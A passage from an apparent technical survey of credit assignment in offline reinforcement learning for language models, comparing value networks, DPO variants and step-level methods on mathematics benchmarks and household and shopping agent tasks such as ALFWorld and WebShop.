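| PPO, ordinary values, λ = 0.99 | 17.29 | 78.90 | 55.08 | 83.76 |
| PPO, in-context values, λ = 0.99 | 16.56 | 79.75 | 57.42 | 83.53 |
| PPO, ordinary values, λ = 0 | 11.46 | 71.50 | 47.81 | 80.38 |
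| PPO, in-context values, λ = 0 | 29.27 | 84.65 | 70.31 | 86.85 |

At λ = 0, where credit comes almost entirely from the value network, the choice of network makes a large difference. With ordinary values, AIME 2025 accuracy is 11.46, barely above the starting model's, and GSM8K and MATH-500 scores are below the starting model's. With in-context values, PPO reaches 29.27 on AIME 2025, the highest of any method. Its ten-point lead over GRPO there amounts to only about three problems, but PPO also scores highest on the other three benchmarks.

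At λ = 0.99 the two networks do about equally well. Manvi and colleagues attribute this to the high λ, which replaces the detailed values with the observed outcome. This explanation works for short solutions but not for long ones. An outcome 1,000 tokens away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so most of the credit early in a long solution still comes from value changes over roughly the next hundred tokens. It is unclear why better values didn't help there, and tests at λ = 1 and between 0 and 0.99 would help to answer this.

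The figure of 1,024 solutions also excludes most of the sampling. Thirty-two attempts at every GSM8K and MATH training problem make about 479,000 solutions, not counting those for DeepScaleR. Both PPO critics learned from that collection, so the comparison between them is fair. DPO and GRPO didn't use it, so their results don't show how well they could have performed with the same total data.

All these results come from one 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong scores. The frozen value network estimates values for the starting policy, and nobody has tested whether it stays useful in a longer run where the policy changes substantially. The method also needs a long context window and enough memory to support it, because the network processes dozens of complete attempts at once.

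### Why the two methods favour opposite settings

DQO worked best at λ = 1 and In-Context Value Learning at λ = 0. The quality of the values may explain this gap, but the two experiments also differ in nearly everything else.

| | DQO | In-Context Value Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemma 7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Input to the value network | Partial solution | Partial solution and other scored attempts |
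| Target for the value network | Depends on λ | Always the outcome |
| Value network during policy training | Still learning | Fixed |
| Policy update | Squared error in the soft Bellman equation | PPO |
| Solutions for the policy | 20 stored per problem | 1,024 in all, from the starting policy |
| Values of λ with published results | 0.95 and 1 | 0 and 0.99 |

The most important difference is probably the target for the value network. Lowering λ in DQO makes the policy rely more on the values and also trains the value network on its own estimates, so either change could have caused the drop from 64.51 to 60.20. Other recent work sets the two separately. Shen and colleagues always train the critic on outcomes, and for the policy they set λ to 1 − 1/(1.5T) in a response of T tokens. The outcome then has about half the weight at the first token, however long the response is. Wang, Li and colleagues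 also kept the critic at λ = 1 while varying the policy's λ, and their critic beat the standard one at every setting they tried.

The experiments by Manvi and colleagues are better evidence that value accuracy determines the right λ, because they keep the model, data and policy update the same. Lowering λ from 0.99 to 0 hurt performance on all four benchmarks with ordinary values and improved it on all four with in-context values. DQO's result agrees with the finding for ordinary values, but it doesn't show that DQO would improve at λ = 0 with a better value network, because DQO's stored solutions also go out of date as the policy changes.

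For an ordinary value network trained on stored solutions, λ = 1 is the safer default in both the policy and value losses. A team that wants a lower λ should change it only in the policy loss, after comparing the network's value estimates with the outcomes of sampled completions on problems outside the training set.

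## Credit for actions in household and other interactive tasks

Unlike a mathematics solution, where the model writes every token after the prompt, a household or shopping task includes replies from the environment between the model's reasoning and commands. These replies affect how much credit an action deserves, and the environment makes it harder to go back and test an alternative action.

### Observations, luck and the turn

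The environment's observations become part of the state, but the model isn't trained to predict them, because it didn't choose them. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) computes the probability of a trajectory from the agent's tokens and masks out the task description and the observations. Without the mask, DPO could train the model to expect lettuce in the fridge just because an attempt that found some there happened to succeed.

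An observation can still change the chance of success. Suppose an agent needs a potato that is equally likely to be in the sink or the fridge, and its chance of finishing the task is 0.6. It goes to the sink. If the potato is there, the chance rises to 0.8, and if not, it falls to 0.4. The value difference would credit the same command with +0.2 or −0.2, depending on luck. A Q-function removes the luck by averaging over everything the agent might observe after the action. When a turn earns no immediate reward, the change in value splits into two parts:

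$$V(s') - V(s) = \underbrace{Q(s,a) - V(s)}_{\text{action}} + \underbrace{V(s') - Q(s,a)}_{\text{observation}}$$

Here Q is 0.6, so the command earns zero credit and the observation accounts for the whole ±0.2.

In math problems, the observation term is always zero because each token leads to only one next state. Wang and colleagues also write ALFWorld's transitions as deterministic, which is correct for the simulator once the room is fixed. But the agent doesn't know what is inside the closed cupboards, so from its point of view the soft Bellman equation behind OREO holds only on average over the possible observations. This adds noise to every stored trajectory.

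The turn is the natural unit of credit because the environment responds to a whole command, not to individual tokens. Zhang describes the problem as finding the turn that mattered and then the tokens within it. The demonstrations Song and colleagues used average 10.1 turns for ALFWorld and 4.9 for WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must buy a product that matches an instruction.

To estimate the value of a turn by sampling, a researcher has to restore the environment as well as the text. In ALFWorld, a program can do this by restarting the room and repeating the earlier commands. A live website may have changed in the meantime, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

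The stored text may also omit something that influenced both the action and the outcome. Zhang proves that it may then be impossible to tell from the text, the action and the outcome even whether the action helped or hurt. For example, a demonstrator who knows where the potato is will walk straight to it, and in the record this will look like good judgement. The problem is smaller for attempts by a language model that saw only the stored text, because hidden facts couldn't have influenced its choices.

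### The action that decides a task

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes two attempts at the same ALFWorld task, cooling a potato and putting it in the microwave. The attempts were made by agents trained with two different methods, described below.

| Turn | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
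| 1 | Go to the sink | Go to the fridge |
| 2 | **Take the potato from the sink** | Open the fridge |
| 3 | Go to the fridge | Close the fridge |
| 4 | Open the fridge | Go to the sink |
| 5 | Cool the potato with the fridge | **Cool the potato with the sink** |
| 6 | Go to the microwave | Go to the microwave |
| 7 | Open the microwave | Open the microwave |
| 8 | Put the potato in the microwave | Put the potato in the microwave |
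| 9 | | Close the microwave |

Success depends on picking up the potato. Both agents find it in the sink, but the failing agent tries to cool it there without picking it up, and the environment returns a message that nothing happens. The agent continues as if the potato were cold, and at turn 8 it tries to put down an object it isn't holding. The mistake thus blocks the goal three turns after the agent makes it, while in the successful attempt, picking up the potato leads to success six turns later.

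Dividing the blame between turns 5 and 6 is less straightforward. The failed command changed nothing in the room, so the agent could still have picked up the potato at turn 6. If this policy usually recovers after such a reply, turn 5 lowered the value only slightly and most of the loss came at turn 6, when the agent walked away, but if it rarely recovers, most of the loss came at turn 5.

Uniform credit lowers the probability of all nine commands, including the one that took the agent to the sink, where it found the potato. It also creates the same conflict as when right and wrong mathematics solutions share text. Turns 6 to 8 contain the same commands in both attempts, so DPO raises their probability in one context and lowers it in the other.

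Xiong and colleagues also credit their method with sending the agent directly to the sink. But this is a single example, and neither the instruction nor the room description gives the potato's location, so the choice may have been luck.

Heating works the same way, with the microwave in place of the fridge. ALFWorld's six task types vary widely in difficulty. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) reports that baseline methods' success rates are as low as 20 percent on tasks that involve two objects and as high as 95 percent on tasks that only require moving one.

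### OREO in familiar and unfamiliar rooms

Wang and colleagues tested OREO on ALFWorld with MiniCPM-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,119 demonstrations to which Song and colleagues had added written reasoning for every action. The fine-tuned model then attempted each training task five times. The table gives success rates within the 40-step limit, with the number of completed tasks in brackets.

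| Method | 134 tasks in unseen rooms | 140 tasks in seen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 67.2% (90) | 62.9% (88) |
| Rejection sampling | 68.7% (92) | 79.3% (111) |
| DPO | 69.4% (93) | 64.3% (90) |
| OREO | 79.1% (106) | 80.7% (113) |

In unseen rooms, OREO completes 13 more tasks than DPO and 14 more than rejection sampling. Each lead is about two standard errors, counting only random variation in the choice of test tasks. In seen rooms, OREO leads rejection sampling by only 2 tasks, which is no evidence of a difference. Across all 274 tasks, OREO leads DPO by 36 (about 3.5 standard errors) and rejection sampling by 16 (about 1.6). This is fairly clear evidence that this OREO run beat this DPO run, but the overall lead over rejection sampling could be due to chance.

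The DPO run may also have been weak. As in the mathematics experiments, its learning rate was a tenth of OREO's, and it made one pass through the data to OREO's three. DPO ended only 3 and 2 tasks above the supervised model it started from, as expected if it had barely trained. It may also have had few pairs to learn from, because a training task yields a pair only when its five attempts include both a success and a failure. If the supervised model solves a task 90 percent of the time, all five attempts succeed with probability 0.59.

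Rejection sampling raised the number of tasks solved by 23 in seen rooms but by only 2 in unseen ones. This may be because copying successful attempts teaches the model where objects tend to be in the training rooms, which doesn't help in other rooms. Wang and colleagues attribute OREO's better result in unseen rooms to its use of failed attempts. This is plausible, but DPO also learns from failed attempts and showed no such gain.

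The ALFWorld experiment also does not show that finer credit caused the improvement, because Wang and colleagues compared the token, step and whole-response versions of OREO only on mathematics. A run on ALFWorld that treated each turn as one action, with the same data and number of passes, would help test this.

### Comparing whole attempts

The simplest way to use failures in an interactive task is to compare a failed attempt with a successful demonstration. Song and colleagues do this in Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO). They fine-tune a model on demonstrations and let it attempt every training task once. When an attempt earns a lower reward than the demonstration, they pair the two and train the model with DPO. They can then repeat the cycle with the improved agent. The method treats every turn in the failed attempt as bad, and they acknowledge that this effectively assumes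 the agent went wrong from the start.

The experiments with Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the following average rewards, multiplied by 100. On ALFWorld, the average reward is the success rate. WebShop also gives partial rewards for products that meet only some of the requirements.

| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 60.0 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 62.9 | 66.4 | 63.6 |
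| PPO (online) | 22.1 | 29.1 | 64.2 |
| ETO | 68.6 | 72.4 | 67.4 |

The agent trained with ETO solves 12 more seen tasks and 7 more unseen tasks than the supervised model. The gain on ALFWorld came from a single round. After the second and third rounds, the agent did worse than the supervised model. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round uses the same tasks and demonstrations.

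The method depended on demonstrations. When Song and colleagues started from the untuned model on WebShop and compared only its own attempts, the average reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Rejection sampling instead raised it to 48.4, and running ETO afterward raised it to 51.2. An agent that rarely succeeds evidently needs successes to copy before it can benefit from comparisons.

In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the comparison is still between whole attempts, but early turns count more. The loss, called DMPO, multiplies the log-ratio of turn $t$ by

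$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}$$

where $T$ is the number of turns, counting starts at zero, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In a ten-turn attempt with γ = 0.9, the first turn has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. Even when γ is almost 1, the weights fall in a straight line, to 0.1 for the last turn.

Shi and colleagues derive these weights from what they see as a flaw in DPO. They argue that in a task with several turns, DPO's derivation leaves a normalising term that varies by state and doesn't cancel between two attempts. They therefore penalise changes in how often the policy visits each state-action pair, which makes the term constant, and normalise for length so that it cancels. Their objection is too strong, because Rafailov and colleagues had shown that the intermediate values do cancel when every action leads to a single next state. The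 values don't cancel when the agent can't predict the observation, so the flaw is real in ALFWorld, but it comes from unpredictable observations rather than the number of turns.

The weights follow a fixed schedule and don't depend on what any action achieved. In the failed potato attempt, γ = 0.9 would give the harmless walk to the fridge a weight of 1 and the unsuccessful cooling step a weight of 0.44. Shi and colleagues argue that the schedule helps when failed attempts end in repeated commands or meaningless words, because it reduces the influence of those late turns. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, DPO's results got worse quickly as the failed attempts got longer, but DMPO's did not.

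On ALFWorld, the two losses performed almost equally. Averaged over three random seeds, Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 88.8 percent of tasks in unseen rooms with DMPO and 88.3 percent with DPO. In seen rooms, it solved 74.2 percent with DMPO and 74.5 percent with DPO. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 55.0 with DMPO and 54.0 with DPO in unseen rooms, and 43.3 and 47.4 in seen rooms. In unseen rooms, then, the choice of base model changed the score by about 34 points, while the choice of loss changed it by one point or less. The Llama scores are also lower than those Song and colleagues report for supervised training alone, probably because Shi and colleagues deliberately kept the garbled failures in this experiment.

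### Locating the turn that went wrong

Song and colleagues also tried to credit single actions. They followed a demonstration up to some turn, had the agent choose the next action, and judged that action by the final reward. Training on the resulting pairs reduced the average WebShop reward to 8.3, compared with 67.4 when training on whole attempts. A lower learning rate and a stronger penalty raised it to 62.8, which was no better than supervised training. Song and colleagues suspect the final reward was too inaccurate a measure of a single action.

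Xiong and colleagues successfully compared individual actions in Iterative step-level Process Refinement (IPR). Their program replays a demonstration up to a given turn and lets the agent finish the task from there. A frozen copy of the starting agent then completes the task five times after the agent's action at that turn and five times after the demonstrator's. On ALFWorld, the agent's action counts as a mistake only if its average reward is more than 0.5 below that of the demonstrator's action, which normally means at least three fewer successes. The agent's own attempt must also have earned less reward than the demonstration.

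DPO then compares the demonstration with the agent's attempt from the mistaken turn onward. The turns before the mistake are the same in both, so they cancel and are not penalized, but every turn after it still gets the same weight. Xiong and colleagues combine this loss with ordinary DPO on whole attempts and supervised training on the demonstrations.

With Llama-2-7B, IPR scored 70.3 in seen rooms and 74.7 in unseen ones, completing about two more tasks than ETO in seen rooms and three more in unseen ones. This is weak evidence because the scores come from the best of several rounds. The five rounds scored 68.7, 70.2, 74.7, 73.5 and 71.4 in unseen rooms, so the choice of round affects the score more than the choice between IPR and ETO. The two methods may also have used different data. The IPR paper's ALFWorld scores for ETO and the other baselines exactly match those of Song and colleagues,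 but the two papers list different numbers of training tasks, 2,851 and 3,321.

The evidence from WebShop is better. IPR beat ETO with all four base models, by 3.3 to 5.8 points on 200 test tasks. Xiong and colleagues also checked their step scores against rules that rate each page the agent reaches. The better of two actions got the higher score up to 82 percent of the time, and agents that were better at the task gave more accurate scores.

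The supervised loss contributed even more than the step comparisons. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, the score fell from 74.7 to 64.9 without the supervised loss, to 70.2 without the step comparisons, and to 72.4 without the whole-attempt comparisons. In Oh and colleagues' mathematics results, by contrast, adding a supervised loss to DPO reduced accuracy. Xiong and colleagues suggest that agents need the supervised loss because incorrect actions far outnumber correct ones, and DPO alone doesn't ensure that the correct ones become more likely.

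Because of this replaying, IPR took 5.3 hours to train on WebShop, compared with 2.5 hours for ETO and 1 hour for supervised training. To reduce this time, Xiong and colleagues trained a network on 70,000 scored actions to predict the step scores. With these predictions, Llama-3-8B reached 70.6 on WebShop, compared with 72.0 with sampled endings and 66.2 with ETO. The predictions thus kept most of the gain over ETO, although the network's training data included none of Llama-3-8B's own actions.

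*Agentic-DPO* (2026) avoids the replays. It takes a state from a demonstration, has the current model propose one action there, and trains the model to prefer the demonstrator's action. Because the method doesn't run the proposed action, no outcome shows whether it was worse. For example, if the demonstrator checked the sink first, training could penalize the model for checking the fridge first, even if that was a sensible way to search. Other methods use units longer than one action but shorter than a whole attempt. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), SDPO compares key segments of an interaction, and HPL divides an attempt into meaningful groups of actions.

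### Value networks for actions

A value network can score actions without replaying them. Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), from *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022), learns a Q-function over single tokens from stored text. It uses the Q-function's scores to adjust the token probabilities of a model that imitates the data, instead of training a new policy on them. An extra loss term keeps the Q-function conservative, which corrects a calibration problem in that adjustment.

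*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) learns a Q-function over whole turns for agents that operate an Android phone. The agent sees a screenshot and issues a command, such as a click at certain coordinates. Replay is unreliable in this setting because pop-ups appear and pages sometimes fail to load. A separate model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judges whether the agent has completed the task, and that judgement is the reward.

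Digi-Q builds on a scheme that trains two estimates from stored turns. It reduces the squared errors

$$\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma V(s')\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(V(s) - Q(s,\tilde a)\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the stored action, $\tilde a$ is one that the current policy would take in the same state, and γ discounts later rewards. The Q-function averages over the observations that followed similar actions, so in principle it separates the action from the luck. Both targets are themselves estimates, which makes this a form of bootstrapping. In DQO, a move towards bootstrapping lowered accuracy, but there it ran over hundreds of tokens. An agent's attempt has far fewer turns, so information about the outcome has fewer stages to pass through.

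Bai and colleagues found that an ordinary vision-language model was a poor basis for these estimates. It could describe a screen but often gave wrong answers about what a click would do. A Q-function built on such a model may estimate only the value of the screen and give every available action the same score. They therefore trained the model to attend to features that change from one screen to the next. Then they froze it and trained only a small network on top, which takes less compute and is more stable than training the whole model.

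Digi-Q improves the policy by sampling several actions from it for each stored screen, scoring them all, and training the policy to imitate the best one. A state-value network can't score all of these actions because it can only evaluate an action whose result is in the data. On a set of Android tasks, Digi-Q achieved a 21.2 percent relative improvement over the best earlier method, and in some cases it matched methods that kept interacting with the phone during training.

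In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) obtain action values from a tree search in the environment instead of from stored attempts. The search runs for up to 30 iterations per task and considers five candidate actions at each point. The researchers then pair each action on the best path with the lowest-scoring alternative from the same state, and use DPO to train a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model on the pairs. The agent, which is left unchanged, proposes five actions at each turn and takes the one that this model scores highest.

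With Phi-3-mini as the agent, this raised the average WebShop reward from 0.30 to 0.61, compared with 0.53 for ETO and 0.44 for rejection sampling. Part of the gain comes from choosing among five candidate actions at test time, which the trained baselines didn't do. Zhai and colleagues tested turn-level credit more fairly by comparing two scoring models, one trained on pairs of actions and the other on pairs of whole attempts. With five candidates, the average reward was 0.61 with action-level training and 0.50 with whole-attempt training, and the gap was similar with three and seven candidates. The test used only 100 tasks, but each comparison kept the agent and the number of candidates the same, so this is some of the more direct evidence that turn-level credit helps.

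The scoring model also worked for agents that hadn't supplied its training data. On WebShop, it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.49 to 0.64 and GPT-4-turbo's from 0.58 to 0.64. *Planning without Search* also keeps the scoring model separate from the agent, for use with models that outsiders can't fine-tune. It trains value functions offline to predict how a task will unfold after a given reasoning step, including how it might go wrong, and the agent uses these predictions to plan. The test tasks include tool use, social deduction and dialogue.

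The methods differ in how much they use the environment after the first demonstrations or logs exist.

| Method | Unit of credit | Use of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | Token | Five attempts per task, before training |
| ETO | Whole attempt | One attempt per task, before each round |
| DMPO | Whole attempt, with more weight on early turns | New attempts, before training |
| IPR | Rest of the attempt from a mistaken turn | Replays and sampled endings, before each round |
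| Agentic-DPO | One action | None |
| Step-level Q-value models | One action | Tree search, before training |
| ILQL | Token | None |
| Digi-Q | One action | None |

A team with old logs and no working simulator could use only Agentic-DPO, ILQL or Digi-Q, unless the logs contained both successes and failures. OREO and DMPO could then train on them too, but the experiments above trained both methods on fresh attempts from the supervised model.

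### Current scores

The highest recent ALFWorld scores come from online training. *TSBPO* (2026), which branches off new attempts from intermediate points, reached 97.8 percent in seen rooms and 96.6 percent in unseen ones with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The evaluation ran every test task ten times, but the results come from only one training run.

| Method | Model | Training | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
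| ETO | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Offline rounds | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| IPR | Llama-2-7B | Offline rounds | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| OREO | MiniCPM-2B | Offline | 80.7 | 79.1 |
| DMPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Offline | 74.2 | 88.8 |
| TSBPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Online | 97.8 | 96.6 |

The methods can't be ranked from this table because their models, demonstrations, number of attempts and turn limits differ. For example, Wang and colleagues allowed 40 steps, while *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), another online method, allows 50 turns. Plain DPO on Mistral scored 88.3 in unseen rooms, well above OREO on MiniCPM-2B, even though OREO beat DPO when both used MiniCPM-2B. Still, TSBPO uses the smallest model in the table, so its lead can't come from using a larger model.

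The comparison of PPO with ETO is the only one here that directly tests online against offline training from the same supervised model. ETO, the offline method, scored more than 40 points higher on ALFWorld. But PPO ended far below its own starting point, so the run shows that online training can go badly wrong, as Song and colleagues say, but shows little about how well it can work. Later online methods have clearly overcome this problem.

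Recent offline work also trains on the observations that ETO masks. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) adds data from other actions that the agent tried, and trains the model to predict the environment's response. In one example, the model learns that examining a closed drawer achieves nothing. Compared with imitating demonstrations alone, this raised success on ALFWorld in three pairs of runs, from 78.1 to 83.6 percent, from 78.1 to 82.8 percent and from 80.5 to 85.9 percent. The extra data need no outcome reward, so the gain comes from better knowledge of the environment, not better credit assignment.

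*OffSeeker* (2026) applies offline training to longer tasks, using about 21,000 DPO pairs to train agents that carry out research. For each task, a strong language model scores several attempts, and the two best and two worst form four pairs. Credit still covers whole attempts, though the score reflects the model's assessment of their logic and accuracy as well as the result.

General-purpose models have reached about OREO's level on ALFWorld without training on it. In *ACCORD* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B, which is more than ten times as large as OREO's model, solved 88 of 109 unseen tasks (80.7 percent) with a standard prompt to reason before each action. ALFWorld is therefore now mainly useful for comparing training methods on small models, as GSM8K and MATH are.

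One idea from the online methods could also work on stored data. *TrajEvolve* (2026) describes how GiGPO, a common online baseline, adds turn-level credit to GRPO by grouping actions that different attempts took from the same environment state. If three attempts reach the sink with empty hands, and only the one that takes the potato succeeds, their outcomes can be compared directly. Such matches are rare in text alone. The five stored attempts per task in OREO's experiment start in the same room, so some of them probably pass through the same situations. Matching them would have to take into account what the agent is carrying and what it has already done, because an agent holding a cold potato at the sink is in a different situation from one with empty hands, even if both have the same view.

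## Checking whether credit fell on the right steps

A model can learn to reach more right answers even when its training credits the wrong steps. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.1 to 37.5 percent, although the critic predicted the direction of value changes no better than chance. Ding and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose steadily during online training, while about 30 percent of its right answers had flawed reasoning throughout. Future Policy Approximation, described earlier, raised accuracy without any information about individual steps.

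A team that wants to know whether its credit assignment works therefore has to test it separately from accuracy.

| Check | What it measures | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Compare values with sampled endings | Whether the network predicts this policy's chance of success | Large errors in one part of the solution, or changes in the wrong direction |
| Find the largest drop in solutions with labelled errors | Whether blame falls on the first wrong step | Large drops on headings and sound steps |
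| Read solutions that reach the right answer | Whether the reward goes to sound reasoning | A flawed share that doesn't fall as accuracy rises |
| Search with the value function | Whether the values can choose between alternatives | No gain over a majority vote among as many samples |

### Predicted values and sampled endings

For the first check, the team cuts solutions to unseen problems at several points, has the current policy write many endings from each point, and compares their success rate with the network's prediction. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 endings per point, which keeps the standard error at or below about 0.03. They counted a prediction as correct if it came within 0.05 of the sampled rate. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the accuracy of PPO's critic started low and reached only about 65 percent. The critic often gave high values to partial solutions that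 almost always failed.

An average over whole solutions can hide where the errors are. In the same experiment, the critic's error grew as solutions went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect the network had memorised common openings and couldn't generalise to the more varied later steps. Wang, Li and colleagues also found that their improved critic's error grew towards the end of AIME solutions, but in the tests of In-Context Value Learning, the ordinary network did worst in the middle third. Because the largest errors can occur in different parts of a solution, it makes sense to report early, middle and late errors separately.

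This comparison should pool right and wrong solutions. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a reward model to predict its own final score from every earlier token. Its early scores were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones. But a perfect predictor would show the same pattern. If a model solves a problem half the time, the correct value at the prompt is 0.5, which looks 0.5 too low among solutions that succeed and 0.5 too high among those that fail.

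Nikulkov also used a test that needs no new endings. It subtracts the current score from the final one and checks whether the difference correlates with the current score. The correlation is zero when the predictions are accurate. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, which means the predictions were not extreme enough. For example, partial solutions with a predicted value of 0.8 might succeed 90 percent of the time, and those with 0.2 only 10 percent. A team that has only stored outcomes can run this test on solutions it kept out of training.

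A critic can pass this test without distinguishing between steps of the same solution. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time, and the critic predicts 0.95 or 0.05 throughout each solution. These predictions are right on average and account for 81 percent of the variance in outcomes, a common measure of critic quality called explained variance. Something like this may have happened in the experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues, where explained variance was high, at 0.7 to 0.9, but the critic barely beat chance at ranking next steps. Testing direction or ranking within a solution is therefore the part of this check that matters most for credit.

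The value networks in OREO and DQO estimate soft values, which also subtract the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The team should therefore subtract β times the log-ratio of each sampled ending from its reward before averaging.

The full version requires many sampled endings. Wang, Li and colleagues used about 5.9 million to compare two critics at five checkpoints. Checking a single offline value network takes far fewer: 100 solutions, with nine cuts each and 32 endings per cut, require 28,800 endings. That is less than a fifth of the 150,000 solutions that Ji and colleagues stored for MATH. With 32 endings, chance adds at most 0.008 to the squared error at each cut.

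### Locating the first wrong step

The second check compares the values with labelled errors. ProcessBench, the usual benchmark, contains solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The grader has to identify the earliest wrong step or label the solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on fully correct ones. A grader with 80 percent accuracy on correct solutions and 30 percent on faulty ones scores 44, and one that labels every solution correct scores 0.

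Researchers need a rule to identify a wrong step from values. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) picks the first step at which the estimated chance that the reasoning is still valid falls below 0.5. Nikulkov tried rules based on the drop in value from one step to the next, which is closer to credit assignment, and used the benchmark's GSM8K part to choose the rule and threshold.

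Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a grader on outcomes in a different way. It estimates a probability $p_t$ that the solution contains an error by step $t$, then combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training compares this prediction with the final result. The weights favour the steps that look most faulty, on the idea that one bad step spoils a solution. The parameter α controls how strongly they do so. The table lists this grader as LCA and Nikulkov's as TCRM. ImplicitPRM computes step scores from the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities, as in DPO.

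| Grader | Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCRM, Llama-3.1-8B | Outcomes | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, Llama-3.1-8B | Outcomes | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| LCA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Outcomes | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| MathShepherd, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampled endings | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
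| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step labels | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step labels | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

Graders that learn only from outcomes do reasonably well on grade-school problems but poorly on olympiad problems, where step labels more than double the score. The differences among outcome-trained graders are less informative because scores depend so heavily on the training data. TCRM averaged only 23.7 when Nikulkov trained it on general preference data instead of mathematics, and ImplicitPRM averaged 32.5 in Jia, Fang and colleagues' comparison.

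None of these is the value network of an offline policy. Neither the OREO nor the DQO paper reports a score on a labelled set, so the table can't include their value networks.

Other sets cover more kinds of error. *GPRM* (2026) describes two of them. In PRMBench, the grader has to find every wrong step, not just the first. In Agent Error Bench, which covers ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA, the grader has to find the earliest critical mistake and, in a harder version, the part of the agent responsible for it. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that the position of the first error varies a lot between agent tasks, and that on one of its datasets the first error tends to come late. A grader that has learned only where errors usually fall could therefore do well on one set of tasks and badly on another.

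### When value and correctness disagree

Even a perfect value function would make mistakes on ProcessBench. In a hypothetical example, a model makes a valid but difficult substitution. It usually can't finish the solution from there, so its chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.4. It then miscopies a number, but it catches most such errors, so the chance falls only to 0.3. The largest drop is at the valid substitution, but a human annotator would mark the copying error.

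Annotation rules widen this gap. Yeadon and colleagues had annotators mark the earliest false statement in a solution, even if the solution later corrected it or another mistake contributed more to the wrong answer. Annotators counted false side remarks as errors but not missing justifications. These rules are sensible for judging an argument, but Yeadon and colleagues note that the rules don't identify what caused the final answer.

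Sampled endings can show why the network's value disagrees with the label. If the model recovers from the labelled error nine times in ten, the high value is correct and the network is fit for training, though it would make a poor grader. If the model almost never recovers, the network has missed the error. Labelled solutions are therefore most useful for finding suspicious cases with little compute. The team can then check those cases by sampling from its own policy.

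### The published examples

The papers on OREO and DQO support their claims about credit with individual example solutions. In the OREO example, described at the start, the value network's estimate falls from 0.816 to 0.385 on a line that gives Betty 50 + 30 = 80 dollars. The arithmetic is correct, but the line adds the wrong amounts, probably because it leaves out the 15 dollars from Betty's parents. The network's estimate therefore seems to respond to more than arithmetic errors.

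Ji and colleagues print a longer sequence for the problem about baseball cards, in which the model wrongly writes x = y.

| Part of the solution | Value after it |
|---|---|
| Defines x and y | 0.668 |
| Writes three equations, the first of them wrong | 0.102 |
| Adds a heading for the next step | 0.001 |
| Derives 0 = 6 and declares the information inconsistent | 0.469 |
| Concludes that the problem has no solution | 0.177 |

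The value drops most at the first error, as it should. The later rise to 0.469 is harder to explain. Finding a contradiction could lead a model to go back and check its equations, which would justify some increase. But 0.469 would be right only if this model recovered from that point about half the time, and Ji and colleagues don't report sampled endings that would show how often it did.

Two more examples from the same paper show a problem with using the size of a drop in value to find mistakes. In one, the model simplifies an expression to y + 7/y when it should have y + 4/y, and the value falls by 0.149, from 0.159 to 0.010. In the other, a correct solution about hours of sleep, the value falls by 0.188 when the model writes the heading "Step 2". Any threshold on the drop that caught the algebra mistake would also flag the heading. A rule based on the fraction of value lost would do better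 here, since the value fell by 94 percent at the algebra mistake and only 22 percent at the heading. The sleep solution also ends with a value of 1.06, although the largest possible reward is 1.

Examples like these show very little about how often a critic works. The baseball solution has eight scored points, with seven changes between them, so a critic that produced random numbers would put its largest drop on the faulty part in about 14 of every 100 such solutions. All three of Ji and colleagues' examples also come from training problems, so the network may have partly memorised how they turn out. The share of correct hits on a few hundred labelled solutions that the network has never seen would be far better evidence.

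### Explicit and implicit values

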